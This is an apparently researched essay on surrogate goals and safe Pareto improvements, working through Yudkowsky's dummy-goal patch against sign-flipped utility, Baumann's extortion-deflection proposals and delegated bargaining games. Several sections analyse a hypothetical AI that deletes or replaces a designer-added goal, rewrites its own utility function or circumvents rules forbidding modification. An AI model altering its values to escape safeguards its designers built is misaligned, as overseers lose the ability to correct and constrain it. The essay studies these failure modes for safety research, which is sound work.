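Yudkowsky considers a patch that keeps V and adds a new worst outcome. The AI acts on U = V + W, where W ranks the existence of a piece of paper bearing a particular number as the worst thing that can happen. The number is found by applying SHA256, a standard formula that turns any text into a random-looking number, to "Nopenopenope" and adding 17. Nobody would write it by accident. If a cosmic ray reversed the AI's goal, the AI would fill the universe with such papers, which Yudkowsky considers no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to write the number instead of threatening to hurt anyone.

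The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann with coining the name a year later. It describes Yudkowsky's version of the idea as independent of theirs.

Suppose V runs from −100 to 100 as before, and W is 0 until the paper exists and −1,000 afterwards. Reversing U gives these scores:

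| Outcome | U, no paper | U, paper exists | −U, no paper | −U, paper exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing world | 100 | −900 | −100 | 900 |
| Empty world | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| World of torture | −100 | −1,100 | 100 | 1,100 |

The reversed AI does best by writing the number and then creating a world of torture. This earns it 1,100 points, compared with 1,000 for writing the number and leaving the world empty. One participant in *Don't even think about hell* noticed that minimising V + W means minimising both. Another replied that W would dominate the reversed AI's behaviour because it is so much larger than V. But a single sheet of paper takes only a moment to produce, and the AI could still use the rest of the universe to minimise V.

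### Making the dummy compete with torture

W protects people only if the reversed AI has to choose between paper and torture. Yudkowsky's description of a universe full of papers implies that every extra sheet lowers W further. Suppose that turning everything into paper would lower W to −1,000 and using everything for torture would lower V to −100. The reversed AI would then get 1,000 points from paper alone, 550 from an even split and 100 from torture alone, so it would make only paper.

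This works because the reversed AI gains more from making paper than from torture with every unit of resources. If each new sheet counted for less than the one before, the AI would switch to torture as soon as the next sheet was worth less than the suffering it could create instead. It would also use anything it could not turn into paper to create suffering. For example, a dummy that takes matter but no computing power might leave the AI with plenty of idle computers, on which it could simulate minds in pain.

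Counting every sheet creates a new danger. If an error reversed only W, the AI would value paper at up to 1,000 points and flourishing at 100, so it would kill everyone to make paper. An AI acting on V alone doesn't have this flaw. The designers would be adding a way for an error to cause extinction in order to remove a way for one to cause torture. Someone who put torture at −9,900 might well accept that trade.

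### Extortion with a pencil

Adding W could change how a correctly working AI behaves, because other people might make the paper. The second participant in the forum discussion overlooked this, and thought the AI would behave the same with or without W because it would never make the paper itself. Under the single-sheet version of W, a flourishing world where somebody has written the number scores −900, which is much worse than the −100 for a world of torture without the paper.

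Anyone who can write the number could exploit this. Suppose a sadist demands that the AI create a world of torture, and the AI thinks there is a one in four chance that he will write the number if it refuses. Refusing lowers the expected score by 250 points, while turning the flourishing world into one of torture lowers it by only 200, so the AI complies. W can outweigh V even without a threat. A flourishing world has a lower expected score than an empty one if the chance that somebody eventually writes the number is above 10%. The AI might therefore decide that it is safest to have no people at all.

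Making the penalty proportional to the number of sheets avoids most of this problem. If the world's resources would make a trillion sheets and all of them together are worth −1,000, each sheet lowers the AI's score by a billionth of a point. An extortionist would need enormous resources to make a significant threat, as he would if he threatened torture. The next section describes how designers could match the two threats more closely.

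Designers who worried only about sign flips could also keep the number secret, since a reversed AI would know it anyway. But extortionists who didn't know about it would still threaten torture. Baumann notes that an agent that adds such a goal to itself faces a similar conflict, because it has to announce the goal to deflect threats but has good reasons to hide it afterwards.

### Errors that bypass the dummy

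The patch assumes that an error reverses the whole of U. If only V changes sign, the AI acts on −V + W. It gets 100 points from torture without the paper and −900 with it, so it tortures everyone and stops anyone from writing the number. Such an error is easy to imagine if V comes from a reward model trained on human judgements and W is a separate line of code. Designers could instead train one reward model to rank the dummy below everything else, so that reversing its output would reverse both. But an error inside that model might still reverse only its judgements about pain.

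U could also be the lower of V and W instead of their sum. Let W be 100 until the paper exists, so that U equals V, and −1,000 after that. The reversed AI can then get its full 1,000 points from the paper, and torture adds nothing. But if somebody writes the number while the AI is working normally, every possible future scores −1,000. As the first participant in *Don't even think about hell* pointed out, the AI then becomes nihilistic, with no reason to prefer a flourishing world to any other.

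The AI would become completely indifferent only if it were certain that the paper existed. If it were 99.9% sure, V would still decide its choices, because its actions would make a difference only in the remaining 0.1% of cases. Unfortunately, a reversed AI would have the same doubt. After writing the number and doing all it could to make sure the paper counted, it would gain a little by using its spare resources for torture, in case the paper somehow did not count.

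### Why the AI might delete W

Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail for a different reason. An AI that can rewrite its own code or build a successor can consider whether to keep W. It would notice that its own dislike of the paper is the only reason anyone is likely to produce it. If its successor didn't care about the paper, no extortionist would bother to write the number.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an extortionist eventually carries out his threat against an AI that runs a flourishing world. The AI measures its losses by U, which ranks the paper below torture, so it expects to lose 50 points if it keeps the single-sheet W. If it deletes W, extortionists turn to torture, and it expects to lose 5% of the 200 points between flourishing and torture, which is 10. It therefore deletes W and puts people back in danger. The designers added W for the sake of V, and by V, keeping W loses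 nothing and deleting it loses 10 points.

In Yudkowsky's terms, U is not reflectively consistent. A decision system is reflectively consistent if it can approve of building another system like itself. Reflective stability is stricter, because the system must approve only of successors that share the property in question. The entry *reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough. A satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but might also approve of building a maximiser, since that would do well enough too. An AI that cares only about paperclips is stable in this respect because it would build only other AIs that care about paperclips.

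Baumann points out that the AI might instead do what its designers did and replace the paper with a new dummy. By the numbers above, this is its best option, because a new dummy is harmless by the current U. Moving threats to it would reduce the expected loss to zero, compared with 10 for deleting W. The successor would then have the same reason to replace the new dummy, and so on indefinitely. This would be much better for people than deletion, because every dummy would be harmless to them. But extortionists would have to keep up with the changes, and some might find it easier to threaten torture.

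A reader of Yudkowsky's article saw that the objection also applies to proposals that remove the worst outcomes from an AI's values. Designers would remove these outcomes to protect the AI against blackmail and cosmic rays, and an AI whose values still included them would have the same reasons to remove them itself.

### When an AI would change its own values

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines such changes in general. An AI normally has a strong reason to keep its utility function, because it evaluates any replacement by the function it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to thumbtacks would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI would change its function only if it expected the change to serve the old function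 better. This will usually require that the AI cares how other agents treat it and that they can at least partly observe its function.

An AI can sometimes do better by changing its utility function than by changing only its behaviour. For example, a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions might threaten to destroy everything the AI values unless its function changes. Changing only its behaviour would not satisfy him.

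Blackmail gives the AI a more ordinary reason to change its values. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could publicly give itself a large penalty for giving in, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. But blackmail is hard to tell from ordinary bargaining. Someone who refuses to accept less than $80 of a $100 split, for example, seems close to the line between them. An AI that defined blackmail too broadly would refuse ordinary trades, or would be unable to buy off an enemy when that was sensible.

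An AI could even benefit from its enemies' attempts to hurt it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents and visibly changes its values so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips. As with Armstrong's B2, the supposed worst outcome is desirable under the original goal.

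These arguments suggest that an AI with plain V might add a dummy on its own, since threats against the dummy do no harm as measured by V. A commenter on Baumann's article thought that an AI advanced enough to act on the whole of human values could do this itself. But designers can't rely on this to protect against a sign flip, because the flip might happen before the AI adds the dummy.

The argument also limits the objection to W. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has little to fear from extortion, so it has little reason to delete W. It would still prefer that a future sign flip lead to torture, which U scores at −100, than to a universe of paper, which U scores at −1,000. But if the chance of a flip were one in a million, deleting W would raise the AI's expected score by only about a thousandth of a point.

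### An event that would happen anyway

Yudkowsky's own repair is to choose a dummy that nobody otherwise cares about but that would happen at least once if the AI did nothing. Deleting W would then lose the AI many points. Suppose the event lowers U by 1,000 points, and preventing it from happening naturally lowers U by 1 point. If the AI keeps W, it expects to lose 51 points, 50 from extortion, as before, and 1 from prevention. If it deletes W, its successor lets the event happen, and it expects to lose 1,010. The AI therefore keeps W, and people lose only the 1 point from prevention.

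Yudkowsky adds that designers would need to balance W against V so that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing the event. A commenter on Baumann's article describes a similar compromise, in which the event is common enough to be worth preventing but easy to prevent almost completely. An AI can rarely be certain that it has prevented something, and with W at −1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the event still happens lowers expected utility by one point. A dummy event that is hard to rule out could therefore take up as much effort as the pencil problem does.

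The AI could also try to get round the repair by deleting W. It would have no further use for W if it could prevent the event permanently, for example by wiping out the only species of flower involved. The event should therefore be one that the AI must keep preventing. Even then, the AI might build a simple machine that prevents the event but doesn't respond to threats, and then delete W. The repair works best if prevention requires so much judgement that only a system that cares about the event could do it.

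### Valuing the modified goal

Baumann thinks Yudkowsky's objection could be overcome. He suggests that an agent could value keeping its modified utility function as an end in itself. The AI gains 40 points by deleting the single-sheet W, so it would have to value keeping W at more than 40 points. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to implement such a commitment. Preventing the AI from changing its utility function might also block changes that people would welcome.

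The comments on his article include a simpler proposal, a rule that forbids the AI to modify this one goal. Someone objected that the AI would look for the nearest action the rule does not cover. It might change how it makes decisions so that it resists extortion, which could have the same effect as changing its values. It might also destroy itself if it thought the risk of an extortionist carrying out a threat outweighed its reasons to survive. Another commenter suggested making the dummy outcome about as hard to bring about as the worst real harm. The AI would then destroy itself only when its real values gave it almost as strong a reason to do so.

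Miller and colleagues offer a better rule, though for a different problem. In their example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance in which each values both objects equally. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, having reversed its original goal through two voluntary changes and without any bug.

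To prevent this, Miller and colleagues propose that an AI that changes its function should also give itself a massive penalty for any later change that makes things worse according to the original function. If designers built the same penalty into an AI with U = V + W, it would apply to any change that lowered expected V. Deleting W would lower expected V by 10 points, so the AI would keep W, but it could still make changes that raised expected V. This seems the most promising form of Baumann's suggestion. It relies on the AI correctly predicting how much a change would lower V, and an error in V would also affect the rule.

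### Choosing a policy in advance

Baumann's other reply doesn't use W. An agent that uses updateless decision theory works out which policy, meaning a complete plan for responding to every situation, would have been best to adopt in advance. It then follows that policy even when a single step looks like a mistake. If the best policy for V is to treat threats to make the paper as seriously as threats of torture, the agent does so. It never changes its utility function, so there is no W to delete.

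Suppose an AI running a flourishing world gives in to nine out of ten threats, losing 10 points each time, and the extortionist carries out the tenth. If the AI takes only threats of torture seriously, it loses an average of 29 points per threat, 20 of them from torture. If it responds the same way to threats involving the paper, and extortionists make those instead, it loses an average of 9 points, all from giving in.

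This plan would fail if the agent decided on the spot. Faced with a threat to make the paper, the agent would refuse to pay, because the paper does no harm by V. Extortionists who foresaw this would go back to threatening torture. The updateless agent pays because its policy of paying leads extortionists to threaten the paper rather than torture.

The best policy might still be to refuse every threat. The AI would lose nothing if this deterred all extortionists, and less than 9 points per threat if fewer than 4.5% of them carried out the torture anyway. Baumann's claim is therefore conditional. An updateless AI would use a dummy only if enough extortionists would carry out their threats against an AI that never gives in, and if extortionists can work out what its policy is.

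The updateless reply answers the self-modification objection for threats but not for sign flips. The dummy exists only in the AI's plan for dealing with extortionists, and the AI's utility function is still V. If an error turned V into −V, the AI would make a new plan, and its goal would again be the world of torture rather than the harmless paper.

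## What a surrogate goal needs in order to work

After a sign flip, the reversed AI chooses between the dummy outcome and torture, so designers can influence the choice by giving W enough weight. An extortionist, however, chooses according to his own interests. He may find that the dummy outcome takes too many resources to bring about, doubt that the AI minds it, or expect to get more by threatening something that several victims care about. Baumann's 2017 article proposing surrogate goals is therefore mostly about how to make a threatener prefer to threaten the new goal instead of the original ones.

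In his example, Bob wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Alice threatens to kill him unless he pays her. Bob then makes himself care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Alice can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Bob may still pay, because he would hate the sphere to exist, but if he refuses and she goes ahead, he stays alive. V covers his money and his life, and W falls when somebody makes the sphere.

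If death would lower V by 100 points and the sphere would lower W by 100, Alice has no reason to pick one threat over the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's 2026 plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, therefore describes a surrogate as something the agent cares about slightly more than its original goal. One extra point of loss from the sphere would be enough if Alice knew exactly what Bob cared about and both threats took her the same effort.

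### Leaving ordinary behaviour alone

An agent that changes its goals usually ends up serving its old ones worse, so Bob wants the sphere to make no difference to his life when nobody is threatening him. Baumann chose the sphere because such objects practically never occur, and he suggests making it even rarer by specifying a temperature or a complicated, irregular shape. Yudkowsky's fix for the self-modification objection instead requires an event that would happen unless the AI prevented it.

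Choosing a rare event does not remove the interference completely. If Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will make the sphere for their own reasons, he expects to lose about a point. He would give up as much as that to prevent it, for example by watching refineries or campaigning for a legal limit on the size of platinum objects. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly worry that an AI that minds burned money might waste resources opposing art installations in which people burn banknotes.

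Baumann considers a dormant surrogate more elegant, in which Bob would mind the sphere only if somebody made it as the result of a threat. Baumann adds that an agent still following its original goals seems to have no incentive to remove such a trigger, which would answer part of the self-modification objection. But a dormant surrogate would not protect against a sign flip, because a sign flip involves no threat to activate it.

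The trigger also has to recognise threats, and whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives examples of real disputes where the two sides disagree about the baseline. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American baseline was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet baseline was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, the baseline seemed to be nuclear war, and almost nothing counts as extortion compared with that. Similarly, when a company in a declining industry wants to cut wages, the union's baseline is the long-standing policy of decent pay, and the management's is a company that makes a profit.

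A detector could err in either direction in such disputes. If it missed a threat to make the sphere, Bob would refuse, and Alice would learn to threaten his life instead. If it mistook hard bargaining for a threat, Bob might overpay a platinum dealer who merely mentioned another customer who wanted spheres. Baumann thinks that teaching neural networks to recognise threats reliably could become a critical problem in preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

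### Keeping the two goals apart

If Bob had chosen "prevent murder" as his surrogate goal, carrying out Alice's threat to kill him would lower both V and W, and she would have no reason to threaten anything else. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate goal to be independent of the original goal, so that one act cannot easily damage both.

Independence does not stop Alice from making two threats at once. Say she demands something worth 30 points to Bob, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that she will carry out a threat if he refuses. If she threatens only his life, he expects to lose 20 points by refusing, so he refuses. If she threatens only the sphere, which he values at 101 points, he expects to lose 20.2 and still refuses. If she threatens both, he expects to lose 40.2 and gives in. The sphere lets her make a much larger threat than she could before, but only if she also threatens his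 life. Making Bob care even more about the sphere would not reliably prevent this, because a threatener may want to make the largest threat she can.

Baumann suggests that the harm to W should instead grow with the size of the sphere, without limit. If Alice needs to threaten 201 points, she can threaten a bigger sphere instead of Bob's life. He presents this as an improvement over a sphere of fixed size, but it has a danger of its own. Bob can lose only so much by dying, whereas Alice could threaten unlimited harm with platinum, so there would be no limit to what she could demand. Enlarging the sphere would have to get harder quickly enough that threatening a huge one was no easier than threatening something equally bad by V.

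### The conflict between credibility and conduct

Alice chooses her threat according to what she believes Bob values. He could tell her about the sphere, but anyone could make the same claim. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn an agent's values largely from its behaviour. Bob looks both ways before crossing the road, locks his door at night and goes to the doctor, which is strong evidence that he wants to live. He has never done anything about platinum spheres. If the surrogate goal leaves his ordinary behaviour unchanged, as it should, he never will, and Alice will have good reason to keep threatening his life.

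If others judge Bob's values mainly by his conduct, he cannot fully satisfy both conditions. He could spend resources opposing platinum spheres to be believed, but he would be wasting them to make the surrogate work. A dormant surrogate makes the problem worse because it is designed not to affect anything he does until somebody threatens him.

Baumann thinks it is easier for Bob to announce the surrogate goal before he adopts it, because he will have reasons to hide it afterward.

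The fuller version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* on Baumann's website adds two obstacles, which he illustrates with a fist fight. An attacker who has not studied his opponent expects a punch in the face to hurt because people in general dislike being punched. He will not believe an opponent who announces that a light tap on the chest would be even worse. A single person cannot fix this, because a large part of the population would have to adopt the same surrogate goal and react accordingly. Baumann suggests that this may partly explain why surrogate goals are so rare among people.

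The other obstacle is that a punch can knock someone out, which ends the fight whatever the victim values. A tap on the chest cannot do this, and the effect would be hard to fake. An attack on an AI's computers might destroy both something it cares about and its ability to resist. The attacker would then have a reason to prefer the real attack to a harmless substitute, even if he fully believed the AI held the surrogate goal.

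Baumann is more hopeful that threateners would believe an AI has a surrogate goal than that they would believe a person does. A threatener might be able to run a faithful simulation of the AI to see how it responds. Developers could also give an AI its surrogate goal from the start, so there would be no change to announce, and build it so that anyone could inspect its goals. Nobody can yet read a language model's goals from its weights, so a threatener would have to rely on tests of its behaviour. These tests could include threats against the surrogate, which don't come up in the AI's ordinary conduct.

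DiGiovanni proposes compensating threateners for their remaining doubts by making a threat against the surrogate work as well as a threat against the original goal that the threatener would lose more by carrying out. Suppose that Alice threatens to run negative advertisements unless Bob's AI gives her 10 points. The AI gives in 80% of the time, and when it refuses, she always carries out the threat and loses 5 points. Her average gain is 10 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = 7 points.

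Now suppose she is only 95% sure that the AI would respond in the same way if she threatened to burn money, and thinks that otherwise it would ignore her. She expects it to give in 76% of the time, so she does as well as before only if burning the money costs her no more than 2.5 points. At $100 a point, the AI would have to treat a threat to burn $250 as seriously as a threat to spend $500 on advertisements. If she were 90% sure, the $250 would fall to about $71. If she were 85% sure, she would prefer to threaten the advertisements even if carrying out the other threat cost her nothing, so the surrogate would fail.

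### Neutrality towards the threatener

Compensating Alice for her doubts makes threats more attractive to anyone who does not share those doubts. Baumann calls a surrogate threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He thinks designers should aim for neutrality. A friendly surrogate helps threateners gain resources, and extortion on average reduces the two parties' combined welfare. A hostile one may provoke threateners into punishing Bob for adopting it. They would attack his life or his money, because he does not yet mind platinum spheres when he is deciding whether to adopt the surrogate.

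It is difficult to say whether the platinum sphere is friendly or hostile. Making a sphere is legal, unlike murder, which makes it more attractive to Alice. But a solid sphere of that size would weigh nearly 900 kg and cost tens of millions of dollars. Although she could recover much of the money by melting it down afterwards, few extortionists could raise it. Baumann notes that circumstances could change, since better mining technology might make the spheres easy to produce, or other uses might take up all the platinum. Costs would also differ between threateners.

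He therefore suggests a surrogate that is independent of the original goal but resembles it in what makes it easy or hard to attack. Designers could use a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate to each situation, rather than choosing one fixed surrogate. The example from Oesterheld and colleagues comes close to this, because burning a sum of money costs Alice whatever she would have spent on the advertisements.

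Baumann also considers leaving the details open. Bob could say that he cares about whichever surrogate he would choose if he could work everything out. But threateners can't target a goal they can't identify, so they might go back to threatening his life unless they could work out the ideal surrogate themselves. Another possibility Baumann raises is that future threateners would tell their targets how best to set up a surrogate, presumably in exchange for one that slightly favors the threateners.

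### What the threatener knows about her own costs

The extra point that Bob attached to the sphere is enough only if he knows what Alice would lose by carrying out each threat. She usually knows this better than he does. For instance, she may have a reputation that would suffer if she killed someone, or a friend who owns a refinery. Baumann modeled this mathematically in 2019 by extending his simple threat game.

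In the model, carrying out a threat against the original goal costs the target T and changes the threatener's payoff by θO. Carrying out a threat against the surrogate costs the target nothing by V and changes the threatener's payoff by θS. Both θO and θS are usually negative, since carrying out a threat normally costs something, and only the threatener knows their exact values. The model assumes that she fully believes in the surrogate, so she threatens it whenever θS is greater than θO. If *p* is the probability that she carries out a threat, the surrogate improves the target's expected payoff by

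*p* · T · P(θS > θO)

where P(θS > θO) is the probability that she finds the surrogate the cheaper one to attack.

The surrogate also makes her a stronger bargainer. Baumann treats the demand as something the two sides negotiate. If they fail to agree, the target loses αT on average and the threatener's payoff changes by αθ, where α is again the threat's credibility and θ is whichever of θO and θS applies. A payment of R therefore leaves the target better off than no agreement by αT − R, and the threatener by R − αθ. The standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the payment that makes the product of these two gains as large as possible. That happens when they are equal, at R = α(T + θ)/2. If carrying out the threat becomes cheaper for her by one point, she can extract α/2 points more. The target's expected loss in bargaining is

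(α/2) · E[(θS − θO)⁺]

where the last part is the average amount by which θS exceeds θO, counting cases where it does not as zero.

In Baumann's example, θO and θS are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of θS is higher by μ. A larger μ means a friendlier surrogate. The table adds illustrative numbers, with *p* = 0.05, α = 0.2 and two values of T.

| μ | Chance that she threatens the surrogate | Average excess of θS over θO | Gain to the target, T = 100 | Gain to the target, T = 2 | Loss in bargaining |
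|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 3.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | 4.61 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

With μ = 0, the surrogate is as attractive as the original goal on average but deflects only half of the threats. Each further increase in μ deflects fewer additional threats and adds more to the average excess. Raising μ from 0 to 1 deflects another 26% of threats and adds 0.64 to the average excess, while raising it from 1 to 2 deflects only another 16% and adds 0.85. Baumann concludes that a target cannot make its bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still be confident that threats will go to the surrogate.

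Whether the surrogate is worthwhile depends mostly on T, the threatened harm. When T is 100 points, the gain in the table is more than twenty times the loss, but when T is 2 points, the loss is larger in every row. A less friendly surrogate would still help a little at 2 points, but the best one, with μ at about −1.2, deflects only one threat in five and is worth about 40 cents at $100 a point. T would be enormous for a threat like a world of torture, so under this model surrogate goals are most worthwhile where the stakes are highest.

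Treating θO and θS as independent is pessimistic. If the surrogate resembles the original goal in the way Baumann recommends, they rise and fall together. Suppose their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of the example's roughly 1.4. A surrogate with μ = 1 then deflects about 98% of threats with an average excess of 1.00. That is more threats than μ = 2 deflects in the table, with about half the excess.

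### What the threatener does not know about the target

The threatener can also be uncertain about the target. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, assigns each goal a vulnerability, which depends on how much the target cares about it, how hard it is to attack, and whether third parties would punish an attack. The threatener estimates each goal's vulnerability, and she is likely to be much surer of her estimate for the original goal, because people are known to fear death and nobody has experience with people who fear platinum.

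If the threatener's benefit from a threat rises in proportion to the target's vulnerability, she will prefer to threaten a surrogate that is even slightly more vulnerable on average than the original goal. A higher average may not be enough if a failed threat is very bad for her and extra vulnerability soon stops helping. One of Baumann's examples is a benefit of 1 − 1/x, where x is the vulnerability. Suppose she knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 10, while the surrogate's is equally likely to be 2 or 20. The surrogate's average is higher, at 11, but she threatens the original goal because that is worth 0.9 to her, while threatening the surrogate is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.95, or about 0.73. Raising the 20 to a million would not change her choice, because the surrogate would still be worth only about 0.75.

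More generally, Baumann finds that if there is any chance that the surrogate is the less vulnerable goal, some threatener would prefer the original one. He also considers estimates that follow a lognormal distribution, which is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. With the same benefit of 1 − 1/x and no uncertainty about the original goal's vulnerability, the surrogate's median vulnerability has to be about 1.6 times the original's if the threatener's estimate of it is typically off by a factor of 2.7, and about 7.4 times if the estimate is typically off by a factor of 7.4. A target that made itself that vulnerable would lose a great deal of bargaining power.

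Uncertainty can also help the target. If a threatener's benefit rises faster at high levels of vulnerability, perhaps because only a very large concession is useful to her, she prefers a gamble, and uncertainty makes the surrogate more attractive to her. Baumann does not know whether real threateners are cautious enough to create a severe trade-off. He thinks targets can probably do more to raise the threatener's average estimate than to narrow its spread. This might not hold for an AI whose goals others could inspect, and transparency would then reduce the uncertainty as well as the doubts about credibility.

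### Several targets with overlapping goals

Suppose Bob has a brother and a sister who also want him to live, and each of the three would give up 20 points to save him. A threat to kill Bob can bring in 60 points. If each sibling adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Bob's sphere frightens only Bob and brings in about 20, so Alice goes back to threatening his life.

They could all adopt the sphere, but their goals overlap only in part. The sister may own a business that Bob doesn't care about. If the sphere also stands in for the business, a threat meant to pressure her also pressures him, and he may lose resources as a result. Baumann's solution is for everyone to use the same mapping from original goals to surrogates, one that preserves the distance between goals. People with the same goal would then share a surrogate, people with similar goals would have similar surrogates,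 and people with unrelated goals would have unrelated ones.

It is unclear how agents would agree on a surrogate goal. Agents who want different surrogates can generate long random numbers, but agents who want the same surrogate and cannot communicate need a Schelling point, an option that everyone picks because it stands out. The choice of a surrogate is so arbitrary that there may be no Schelling point.

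Each agent might also do better by breaking the agreement. If the sister quietly adopts a rarer surrogate, fewer threats affect her, and she uses fewer resources to deal with them. The sphere is then worth only 40 points to Alice, while Bob's life is still worth 60. But Baumann also suggests that agents might prefer a common surrogate if the others who share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. He thinks settling the question requires a better understanding of threats among many agents, which nobody has yet.

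### Surrogates whose violation does good

Since the surrogate can be almost anything, Baumann asks whether it could be chosen so that carrying out the threat helps the target. Bob would choose an outcome that is ideal or nearly ideal by V and make himself dread it. Alice might then have to threaten, for example, to give $500 to a children's hospital. If she followed through, the world would be better by V than if she had never approached him. With an AI in Bob's place and far larger stakes, the worst outcomes of extortion would become some of the best. The idea resembles Armstrong's B2 and Miller and colleagues' green paperclips.

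Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle because it interferes with other goals. Platinum spheres rarely come up, but an agent with good values spends much of its time on things that are good by V. If a donation to a hospital raises V by 50 points and lowers W by 150, an AI acting on V + W would try to stop people from donating. A dormant surrogate could perhaps avoid this, but only if its detector reliably recognized threats. If the detector mistook a charity's fundraising appeal for a threat, the AI would pay to prevent the donation.

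Because people admire donors, Alice might also gain enough from the gift to want to make it anyway, and her proposal would then be a warning in Schelling's sense. It would be harder, too, to convince her that the AI dreads the donation. With the sphere, Bob hopes that his AI refuses only because he would keep the money. With the hospital, he also hopes that Alice will follow through, so she has more reason to suspect that the AI is pretending.

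## Safe Pareto improvements and whether behaviour stays the same

Baumann's conditions for a surrogate goal concern what Alice believes and how bad each threat is for her. A further question is whether she and Bob will bargain as before once carrying out a threat does little damage. Researchers have studied this mainly through safe Pareto improvements, which the Center on Long-Term Risk describes as a more rigorous and general treatment of Oesterheld's original idea. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have acted, so nobody has to predict who would have given in.

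### Delegates who play a changed game

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider owners who leave a strategic decision to delegates, such as lawyers or AI systems. Normally, each owner tells their delegate to play for the owner's true payoffs. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe the alternative, in which the owners jointly tell their delegates to use only some of the available actions and to act on payoffs that differ from the true ones.

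The theory assumes that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing such actions can make others dominated, so the removal is repeated until no dominated actions remain. The theory also assumes that delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

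Suppose the owners change the game so that, on the payoffs they give their delegates, it is isomorphic to what remains of the original after the removals. The delegates then do the counterpart of whatever they would have done in the original. If every counterpart is at least as good for every owner in true payoffs as the outcome it replaces, and at least one is better for some owner, the change is a safe Pareto improvement.

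The owners therefore don't have to agree on how the original game would have gone. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both expect to win, no compromise looks better to both of them, and a driver who expects to lose has a reason to hide it. A safe Pareto improvement avoids both problems. Each delegate is also told to play the original game unless the other side's delegate has matching instructions, so an owner who offers the change can't be exploited by one who declines it.

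### The water-gun game

Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the idea with a blackmail game. Alice's delegate threatens Bob's with a gun, and is either bluffing or committed to firing if Bob's delegate refuses. In the changed game, Alice's delegate may use only a water gun, but both delegates treat it as real. The table gives the true payoffs, with Bob's first.

| Outcome | Real gun | Water gun |
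|---|---|---|
| Bob's delegate gives in | −10, 7 | −10, 10 |
| Bob's delegate ignores a bluff | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |
| Bob's delegate refuses and Alice's fires | −100, −20 | −1, −1 |

The delegates act on the real-gun numbers in both games. Without special instructions, nobody would hand over money to someone with a water pistol, so nobody would use one to make a threat. This inference goes slightly beyond the theory's first assumption, because giving in to both kinds of gun is never better than giving in only to real ones, but is equally good whenever the gun is real.

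Suppose Bob's delegate gives in eight times out of ten, ignores a bluff once, and gets shot once. With real guns, Bob loses 18 points on average and Alice gains 3.1. With water guns, Bob loses 8.1 and Alice gains 7.9. Different odds would change these averages, but neither owner would do worse with water guns.

As with any surrogate goal, Bob's delegate hands over the 10 points as often as it would without one. Baumann points out that designers can combine surrogate goals with any other measure against extortion, and Bob would need such a measure to keep his points.

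Alice's average gain has also more than doubled, which makes blackmail more attractive to her. The guarantee only compares two ways of playing a game that has already begun, so it does not cover how often Alice would start one.

### The caravan and the bandits

Kovařík's main objection is that delegates may not keep playing the same way. The two assumptions ensure that a particular delegate treats the water gun like a real one, but not that Bob, knowing the gun contains only water, will choose the same delegate. Kovařík argues that the guarantee would hold in full only if everyone acted outside the game as if nobody had ever thought of safe Pareto improvements.

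In his example, a merchant sends a caravan carrying $10 worth of goods along a route where bandits live. Each side spends $1 on food, unless the bandits leave the caravan alone and forage. If armed bandits attack and the caravan gives in, the commotion ruins $2 worth of goods and the two sides split the rest. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides. Under a safe Pareto improvement, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. The merchant's payoffs are as follows.

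| The caravan's response | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | $3 | $4 |
| Resist | −$2 | $9 |

By default, the bandits attack and the caravan gives in, which leaves each side with $3. If the bandits come unarmed, the merchant gets $4 if the caravan still gives in, but could get $9 by telling it to resist. If a share *x* of the bandits still carry weapons, resisting earns the merchant an average of 9(1 − *x*) − 2*x* and giving in earns 4(1 − *x*) + 3*x*, so resisting is better when more than half of the bandits are unarmed.

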